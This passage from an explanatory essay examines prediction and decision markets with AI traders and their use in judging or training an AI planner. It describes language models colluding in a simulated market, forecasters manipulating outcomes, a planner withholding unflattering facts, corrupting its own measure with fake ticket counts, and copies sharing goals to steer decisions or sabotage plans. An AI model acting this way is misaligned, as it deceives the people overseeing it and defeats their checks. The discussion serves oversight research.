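Prophet Arena also calculated what each model would have earned by betting $1 in every market on whichever side was cheaper relative to the model's forecast. GPT-5 would have got back an average of 94 cents per dollar, the most of the five models highlighted. Bets based on the market's own probabilities would have returned 90 cents. Using GPT-5's forecasts therefore reduced the loss, but not by enough to cover the cost of trading at the quoted prices.

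A real trader wouldn't bet on every market. In TimeSeek, Claude's forecast differed from a price between 40 and 60 cents by more than 20 points on 68 occasions, and betting on Claude's side would have won 81 percent of the time. At 50 cents a contract, the average profit would be about 31 cents before costs. When the price was below 10 cents or above 90, Claude's side won only 20 percent of disagreements that large. Lee and colleagues caution that they haven't validated a trading strategy. Some of the 68 forecasts were also repeats on the same markets, so they represent fewer than 68 independent bets.

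AI traders could also make quiet markets easier to use, because a program can watch the news and withdraw an outdated offer before anyone accepts it. But programs can also accept slower people's outdated offers, which could drive those people away. This would harm a market on a plan most if the bus drivers or engineers who left knew things that no program could read.

### What a forecast costs

Hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. An AI forecast is far cheaper. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. As a rough example, a forecast that uses 200,000 tokens at an average of $5 per million, and ten web searches at one cent each, would cost $1.10. Running it ten times and averaging the results would cost $11.

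In the earlier example of a city with 50 possible plans, a trader could expect to earn only $24 for improving all six forecasts for one plan. That would not cover $2,500 of human research, but it would cover six AI forecasts costing $6.60 in total. The city could therefore keep its original subsidy and still attract traders to every plan, provided that their forecasts improved on the opening prices.

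But the city could also buy the AI forecasts directly. All 300 would cost $330, or $3,300 with ten runs each, and there would be no refunds, manipulators or traders with a stake in the decision. Even splitting one forecast into 1,024 background cases would cost about $1,100. The market would be worth its subsidy only if it added information the city's own AI lacks, such as an engineer's doubts about a bridge, or showed which of several AI systems to trust most.

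Cheap research also doesn't shorten the wait for a payout. A trader who pays $1.10 to learn that a ten-year contract is underpriced by 20 points would still earn more from a bond if her stake earns no interest.

### A thousand copies of one trader

Markets owe much of their accuracy to the fact that different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Copies of one AI model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of *n* traders makes a forecast whose error has variance *σ*², and the errors of any two traders have correlation *ρ*. The sum of the errors contains *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *ρσ*² each. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

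*σ*² × [ *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n* ].

Adding traders shrinks only the second term toward zero, so however many there are, their average is never more accurate than that of 1/*ρ* independent traders. The table gives the number of independent traders whose average would be as accurate as theirs.

| Correlation between errors | 10 traders | 100 traders | 1,000 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
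| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

If each copy of an AI trader has a typical error of 20 points and the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the average forecast of a thousand copies has a typical error of 19 points. Adding one person who is no more accurate than a single copy, but whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would reduce it to about 14 if her forecast counted as much as their average. A market wouldn't automatically give her that much weight. She would have to bet against all thousand copies, and their agreement might look to observers like strong evidence that she was wrong.

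Bots that use different models may still make some of the same errors because they share sources. The winning bot in Metaculus's spring tournament, the best open-source bot and the best of Metaculus's own bots all used the news service AskNews, so all three could miss a story that it missed. Different models don't necessarily share all their errors, though. The maker of the open-source bot included the model Grok partly because its errors had a low correlation with the other models' errors.

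In the tournaments, adding bots to a team soon stopped improving its forecasts. In the spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2, with no clear gain from the third bot to the tenth. Larger teams did worse. In the summer, the ten best bots scored −0.26 against the professionals, but all 274 together scored −12.08. The larger teams probably did worse because the extra bots were less skilled and Metaculus's method of combining forecasts, usually a median, weighted them all equally. Shared errors can stop a larger team from improving, but they can't explain why it got worse. A market would handle this better over time, because weak traders would lose their money.

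In TimeSeek, averaging Claude's forecasts with those of Kimi K2.5, the best available partner, reduced Claude's squared error by only about 2.5 percent. Much of this error comes from chance in the events themselves, which no second forecast can remove, so the figure understates how much the two models' mistakes differed.

A market is also easier to manipulate when most of its traders run on the same model. A contractor who wants his project approved would have to fool many human traders separately, because each has her own sources. If the traders share a model, he needs only one misleading report that raises the model's forecast for his project, and every copy will bet his way with the money in its own account.

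### Collusion and learned manipulation

Copies that agree by accident do less harm than traders who cooperate against the organiser. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied cooperation between language models in a simulated market for goods. Two firms, each run by a model, repeatedly chose how much of several products to make, and prices fell as total output rose. The firms could reduce competition and raise their profits by dividing the products between them. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that models with a memory of past rounds did this without being told to collude or being able to communicate directly.

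The researchers tested six pairs of models, three identical and three mixed, and ran 90 trials under each set of rules. With no restrictions, half the runs ended in severe collusion. Written instructions not to collude brought no reliable improvement. Under the third set of rules, software checked the public market results for signs of collusion and applied penalties from a published list. Severe collusion fell to five of the 90 runs (5.6 percent), and average severity fell from 3.1 to 1.8 on the researchers' scale.

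In a prediction market that uses Hanson's market maker, the sponsor's total payment depends only on the opening and closing forecasts, so a group of traders can't earn more by trading among themselves. But in a decision market with refunds, a group that shares its profits can behave like the single last trader in Othman and Sandholm's example. It can make the worse plan rank first, and no member has a reason to correct the price. Hudson's zero-sum scoring has a similar weakness. The organiser would also find it harder to detect collusion than the researchers did, because even honest copies of one model would place the same bets at the same time.

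AI traders can also learn to manipulate individually. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) simulated a decision market with small learning programs as traders. The decision maker wanted to choose a good urn from two, and each program saw some of the balls drawn from them. The programs took turns changing the public forecast for both urns, then adjusted their behaviour to earn more in the next round.

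When the decision maker chose by lottery and divided payments by the probability of the option chosen, the programs quickly learned to report accurately, and decisions improved as efficiently as those of a single program with all the information. Under a deterministic rule, the programs learned to manipulate the forecasts, though the decisions were often still surprisingly good. Most people in the Mechanical Turk experiment failed to find the profitable lie within 15 minutes, but a program that trades thousands of times and keeps the strategies that make money can find it even if no one intended to deceive.

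## Using conditional forecasts to judge an AI's plans

An AI system can write a transport plan as well as forecast its results. If the city's AI knows more about bus networks than anyone on the council, its plans may be better than any the council could write. But the council will also struggle to tell a good plan from one that merely reads well. Conditional forecasts offer a way to choose:

1. The council picks an outcome measure, such as the number of bus journeys people make in ten years' time.
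2. The AI submits several plans, and the council adds the option of changing nothing.
3. Traders forecast the measure for each option in separate conditional markets.
4. The council adopts the plan with the best forecast, provided that it beats changing nothing by a set margin.
5. Ten years later, the exchange settles the trades on the adopted plan.

Here the forecast serves as approval, but it could also serve as a reward for training the AI. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust a system to produce more of whatever earned a high reward. They can't wait ten years for each plan's outcome, so they would use the forecast as the reward and train on thousands of plans within weeks.

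### Judging is easier than planning

People can often spot a flaw in a plan they couldn't have written. A driver who knows that a double-decker bus won't fit under a certain bridge can bet against any plan that routes one under it, even if the driver couldn't design a timetable.

Developers already train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers. In *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) point out that a rater who knows less than the AI may reward what looks good to her instead of what she would want if she knew more. The problem of supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor is called scalable oversight. Traders can be fooled too, but they lose money when a plan turns out worse than they expected, so they have a reason to look past its presentation.

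That reason is much weaker in training, because almost none of the plans will go ahead. Suppose the AI drafts 100,000 plans and various cities carry out ten of them, chosen at random. If *b* is 10,000, a trader who improves a forecast by ten points would earn $201 on average if the market settled, but the chance of that is only 1 in 10,000. She therefore expects to earn about two cents, which doesn't cover even a $1.10 AI forecast. Raising *b* to about 550,000 would increase her expected earnings enough to cover it, but the sponsor would then expect to pay traders about $110,000 in total, the same as it would cost to buy 100,000 AI forecasts directly.

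The random choice that gives traders a reason to forecast honestly is also dangerous here, because it commits cities to carrying out plans from an AI they don't yet trust. Traders also don't lose money on a wrong forecast until ten years after developers have used that forecast to train the AI.

### Proposals that settle on human judgment

The best-developed proposals of this kind avoid waiting for a plan's outcome by forecasting a person's opinion instead. In *AI safety via market making* (2020), the researcher Evan Hubinger describes two models and a human judge. The first model predicts what the judge will think of a question once she has heard all the arguments. The second produces whatever argument will move her furthest from that prediction. They repeat this until the predictions stop changing, and the developers then keep only the first model.

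For example, the first model might predict that a council member will end up 70 percent confident in a plan. The second model then shows her a report on the low bridge, and her confidence falls to 40 percent. The first model revises its prediction, and the second looks for another argument that changes her confidence. With enough training, the first model should predict her final confidence from the start. Hubinger compares the first model to a market maker that quotes a price, and the second to a trader who profits by changing the event itself.

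The second model must maximize only what its next argument earns, or it could earn more by releasing its evidence in small pieces. The judge must also be able to reach the right answer from the arguments she hears, which a commenter showed can be demanding. Suppose she has to check the total of 1,024 costs but can add only two numbers at a time. In a debate, where two AIs argue opposite sides, one can point to the half of the list where the other's total is wrong, then to half of that half, and reach a single disputed entry in ten steps. In market making, she would need to see about a thousand additions, because she has no reason to trust a model's claim about half the list.

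Hubinger replied that the second model could cite the first model's answers to smaller questions. The commenter answered that such citations can be circular. A model might justify 2 + 5 = 8 by citing its own answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and justify 8 − 5 = 2 by citing 2 + 5 = 8. With arithmetic, the judge can insist on simpler and simpler questions until she can check one herself, but it's less clear what the simpler questions would be for a transport plan.

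In *From Competition to Coordination*, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025) tried a simplified version in which one language model plays both roles and no human takes part. One copy of the model answers a yes-or-no question with a probability, a second argues against that answer, and the first answers again, up to ten times. Across five sets of questions on facts, common sense and ethics, the final answers of Qwen models were right 6 to 10 percentage points more often than their first answers. The average change for GPT models ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 2.7. The larger of the two open GPT models did slightly worse on four of the five sets.

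Comparing the final answer with the first doesn't show how much the arguments helped, because a model may also improve just by reconsidering. The questions had known answers, and Gho and colleagues say they did not test the method against deceptive participants. A council would risk being deceived if the AI wanted its plan approved.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed markets with AI traders and human judges. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes his general idea of starting from a fact one wants to know and designing a market to elicit it. The Daily Hodl (2025) reports his later suggestion to let anyone enter a model and have a human jury evaluate the models. He argues that this is more robust than using one built-in model, because the models differ and outsiders earn money by noticing faults.

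*Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, describes a trial of this approach. Entrants submitted models that estimated how much credit each of about 4,300 software projects deserved for contributing to Ethereum. Between 50 and 70 jurors compared a sample of the projects, and the organisers ranked the models by how well they matched the jurors' judgments. Entrants didn't know which projects the jurors would compare, so their models had to do well on all of them. Buterin committed more than $170,000 for the projects, to be divided according to a combination of the best models.

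These methods give an answer within days or weeks, which makes them much more practical for training. But they can't correct a mistake that the human judges would still make after hearing every argument. If all the judges miss a defect that is slow to appear, the models that also miss it score best.

### Picking the best of a hundred

Suppose the AI submits 100 plans whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one unit. The market prices each plan at its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error, also with a standard deviation of one unit. The prices then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 units.

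The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning plan trades at about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5 units. True values and errors contribute equally to the spread of prices, so on average half of that 3.5 is error and the plan is worth about 1.8 units.

That is still far better than an average plan, but less than the 2.5 the best plan would be worth. The inflated forecast does more harm when the council compares the plan's forecast value with its cost. If the plan costs 2.5 units, the council will think it is gaining 1 unit when it is losing 0.7.

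Traders who expect this could correct for it. If they know that errors are as large as real differences, they should halve every estimate, and the winning plan would then trade at its average true value of 1.8. Halving all the prices doesn't change their order, so the council would adopt the same plan but would know what to expect from it.

If some plans are harder to judge than others, the correction should also change the order. Suppose traders' raw estimates are 3 units for an unusual plan, whose error has the same spread as the true values, and 2 units for a familiar plan, whose error is half as large. The best estimates are

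3 × 1/(1 + 1²) = 1.5 and 2 × 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 1.6,

so the familiar plan is the better choice.

Refunds limit how much one trader can earn by making this correction. If she sells the leading plan's contract at 3.5, she expects to gain 1.8 units, but only if the plan stays in the lead. The runner-up typically trades at about 3.0. If she pushes the leader's price below that, the council will choose the runner-up and the exchange will refund her sales. To lower the winning price further, she has to sell all the leading plans together, and only her sales of the chosen plan will earn anything.

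Traders also need to know how large their errors usually are, which they can learn only from plans whose markets have settled. Neither the urn experiments nor Optimism's grants contest shows how much of the correction traders would make.

A powerful planner makes the correction harder, because it can search far more than 100 plans and some errors are much larger than expected under a normal distribution. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has a hidden flaw, so that traders price it at 8 units when it is worth −5. The table shows the average true value of the plan with the highest price.

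| Plans searched | No flawed plans | One plan in 1,000 is flawed | Chance of adopting a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | −2.3 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | −5.0 | Over 99% |

Searching more plans always helps if none are flawed, but if some are, searching a thousand plans does worse than picking one at random. The council could protect itself by limiting how many plans the AI may consider, but it sees only the plans the AI submits.

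Training has the same effect as a very long search, because each adjustment makes the AI more likely to produce plans that traders overprice. Halving every price wouldn't help, since the same plans would still earn the highest rewards. Traders would have to work out which kinds of plan they overprice, while the AI kept finding new kinds.

### Forecasts that change the result

The forecasts in that example had no effect on how well a plan worked, but real forecasts can change the outcomes they predict. If the city publishes a forecast that a new bus line will succeed, shops may open near it and bring in passengers.

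Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, models this in a simple way. Suppose a plan has a 60 percent chance of success, and publishing a forecast moves that chance a quarter of the way towards the forecast. A forecast of 60 percent would then be exactly right. But under the quadratic rule, the forecaster does best to report 65 percent, which raises the real chance to

0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 65 = 61.25 percent.

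She is now wrong by almost 4 points, but she gains because events that are closer to certain are easier to predict. For a plan with a 40 percent chance, she would report 35 percent and push the real chance down to 38.75 percent. If forecasts moved the chance by two fifths of the gap, she would report 80 percent for the first plan, and its real chance would be 68 percent.

Larger effects can change the outcome entirely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money after seeing the forecast *p*, and the chance of a run becomes

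*p* − 1.5 × (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

| Forecast of a run | Chance that results | Expected quadratic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.82 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.52 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.82 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.89 |

Three different forecasts would prove accurate, but none of them earns the AI the most. It earns the most by announcing that a run is certain, which makes a run almost certain.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no questions, a payment formula can keep such errors as small as the designer likes, if forecasts have only a limited effect on events. But the rewards have to vary enormously. A forecaster might earn millions of dollars for an accurate forecast near 67 percent and only cents for an equally accurate one near 50 percent. With three or more possible outcomes, no formula can make the errors arbitrarily small.

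They also find that a market is less prone to this problem if each trader has only a small share of it. A small trader can't move the forecast enough to change events, so her best strategy is to predict what will happen at the current price. The market then ends up close to one of the accurate forecasts, though not necessarily a desirable one. In the bank example, traders who keep moving the price towards the chance that results from it will take it to 90 percent if it starts above 60, and to 10 percent if it starts below. If one AI system controls most of the money, the market is no better than a single forecaster.

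Developers could avoid rewarding a forecaster for changing events by treating each outcome as fixed when they adjust the model. Hudson warns that the forecaster could still start changing events. For example, developers might keep whichever of several models scores best, or a model trained on historical data might infer after release that it can now influence what it predicts.

### What conditioning on the plan removes

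A forecast of Covid-19 cases can turn out wrong because of how officials respond to it. If they impose social distancing whenever the forecast is high, and distancing prevents the cases, a high forecast will be wrong. If they do nothing when the forecast is low, a low forecast will be wrong too. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses this example to show why conditional forecasts help. The forecaster can report that cases will be few with distancing and many without it, and both statements stay true whichever policy the officials choose.

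This works only if the forecast affects the result solely through the choice of policy. In the city's case, a confident forecast may also attract shops and drivers after the council adopts the plan. Conditioning on adoption doesn't remove that effect. The city could prevent this by keeping one forecaster's report confidential, but a public market has to display its prices.

A forecaster who makes conditional forecasts can also still influence which plan the council adopts. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules generally fail in this setting, as Othman and Sandholm found for decision markets. One of their remedies rewards the forecaster for how well the decision maker does, plus a suitably scaled bonus for accuracy. This again requires the council to express everything it cares about as one number.

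Their other remedy bases the payment on an unbiased estimate of the gap between the forecast and the true probabilities. For a yes-or-no outcome, estimating the squared gap without bias takes at least two independent results, so that the organiser can multiply the forecast's error on one by its error on the other. That could work for a medical treatment given to many patients, but not for a plan that can be carried out only once, such as rebuilding a city's bus network.

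### What the planner leaves out

The AI that writes a plan also decides what to disclose about it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example of how a seller of information can gain by withholding some of it. An event has a 10 percent chance. One fact raises it to 40 percent, and a second fact brings it back down to 20. If the buyer pays according to how useful the information seems to her, a seller who knows both facts earns more by revealing only the first. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the buyer would estimate that the first fact alone improved her expected score by 0.31, but that both together improved it by only 0.04. A planner could likewise mention a successful pilot and omit a later one that did worse.

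A market gives other people a reason to look for the second fact. With *b* at 10,000, a trader who finds it and lowers the price from 40 cents to 20 expects to earn about $900 if the plan goes ahead. But she earns nothing if her discovery leads the council to reject the plan, so traders have the least incentive to expose the most serious flaws.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose rewarding such discoveries directly. Copies of an AI take turns adding information. When no copy has anything more worth adding, a human uses everything she has learned by then to estimate how much each contribution improved her decision. A copy that revealed only the flattering fact would risk losing its reward when the next copy revealed the other one. Their proposal generalises Hubinger's method to problems other than yes-or-no forecasts.

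They admit it can also suppress the truth. Suppose a first fact correctly favours a plan, a second fact misleadingly undermines it and costs little to produce, and a third would settle the matter but costs 100 units. The first copy expects the second fact to follow and knows that nobody will pay for the third, so it says nothing and the human rejects a good plan. In *Carroll Mechanisms*, Brown and McCormick (2026) tried to reward traders for revealing their reasoning, using bets on whether one claim undermines another. They couldn't find a version that did this without creating new ways to exploit the market.

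Even traders who know everything about a plan can approve a harmful one, because they forecast only the outcome measure. Suppose one plan would bring the city 70 million real bus journeys a year, while another would bring 40 million but install ticketing software that reports 90 million. Traders who understand the software will price the second plan at 90 million, so the market will favor it. The more accurate the market is, the more reliably it rewards an AI for corrupting the measure. A trader could profit by exposing the fraud only if exposure led the city to correct the figures before the market settled.

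### When the traders resemble the planner

If the AI picks its favourite of the 100 plans and submits only that one, a market can reveal that the AI has overrated it. The AI's own estimate of the plan would be about 3.5 units. Traders whose errors are equally large but unrelated to the AI's would price it at 1.8 on average, which is correct. But if their errors have a correlation of *ρ* with the AI's, the average price is

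1.77 × (1 + *ρ*).

Copies of the same model might have a correlation of 0.9, which would make the price about 3.4. The council would see that the planner and the market agree, and might take this as confirmation.

As a safeguard when markets compare all 100 plans, the council could use one group of traders to choose a plan and a second group, whose errors are unrelated to the first's, to estimate its value. By the same arithmetic, selection wouldn't inflate the second group's estimate, because that group's errors played no part in the choice.

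Shared goals are more dangerous than shared errors. If the planner and the traders are copies of one system and share the goal of getting a certain plan adopted, the traders can push down the prices of rival plans. They lose nothing if those plans are then rejected, because their trades are refunded. The copies don't need to communicate, since each can identify the plan it would have written.

If the AI helps carry out the plan, its trading copies could also make money by betting that the results will be poor, because the AI can then make sure that they are. OldTek's chief executive had a similar opportunity, but a company can ban him from betting against it. A city would find it much harder to tell which accounts belong to copies of its planner, or whether a model from another company had learned similar goals.

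### Simpler judges

The city could instead buy forecasts directly from an AI, at about $110 for 100 plans, and score the forecast for the plan it adopts.

Using several different forecasters would be better than using one. Suppose the council averages five forecasts for each plan, each with an error as large as before. If the errors are independent, the winning plan is worth 2.3 units instead of 1.8, and its forecast is about 0.5 too high instead of 1.8. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the winning plan is still worth only 1.8. The five forecasts would cost $550, so the difficulty is finding forecasters that make different mistakes.

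Even so, the city would depend on the forecasters' honesty. Paying a single forecaster for accuracy gives it a reason to steer the council towards predictable plans. Zero-sum scoring of several forecasters removes that reason only if they know the same things and don't collude. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in April 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, argued for building a "Scientist AI", designed to model what is true instead of pleasing people. If developers could verify that such a system was honest, a city would have much less need for payment rules. Without that verification, a dishonest forecaster might still answer every question the city could check accurately.

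Alternatively, a panel of people could see the forecasts and judge the plan themselves. They can reject a plan because they don't understand it, or because it gives the planner control over the ticket counts. They can also consider effects that the outcome measure leaves out. But they are slow and open to persuasion, and their pay doesn't depend on what happens ten years later.

| Judge | Main advantage | Main weakness |
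|---|---|---|
| Conditional market | Anyone with relevant knowledge can profit from it | Refunds, manipulation and the long wait for payment |
| One AI forecaster | Cheap enough to use on every plan | Its blind spots and any wish to steer the choice go unchecked |
| Several different AI forecasters | Independent errors partly cancel out | They may share errors or collude |
| Human panel with forecasts | Can reject plans for reasons the measure omits | Slow, and a persuasive plan can mislead it |

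For training, a panel could review a small random sample of plans, and developers could evaluate the rest using the forecasters that best match the panel's judgments, as in the Ethereum trial. The AI would then learn to satisfy the panel, even when the panel is wrong. Approval involves only a few plans, so the panel could read every one.

The council can also combine a panel with a market by having the panel review the plans and publish its findings before trading opens. This avoids the decision selection bias that a review after trading would bring back. Traders would start with the panel's evidence, and the council could still choose by price among the plans that passed.
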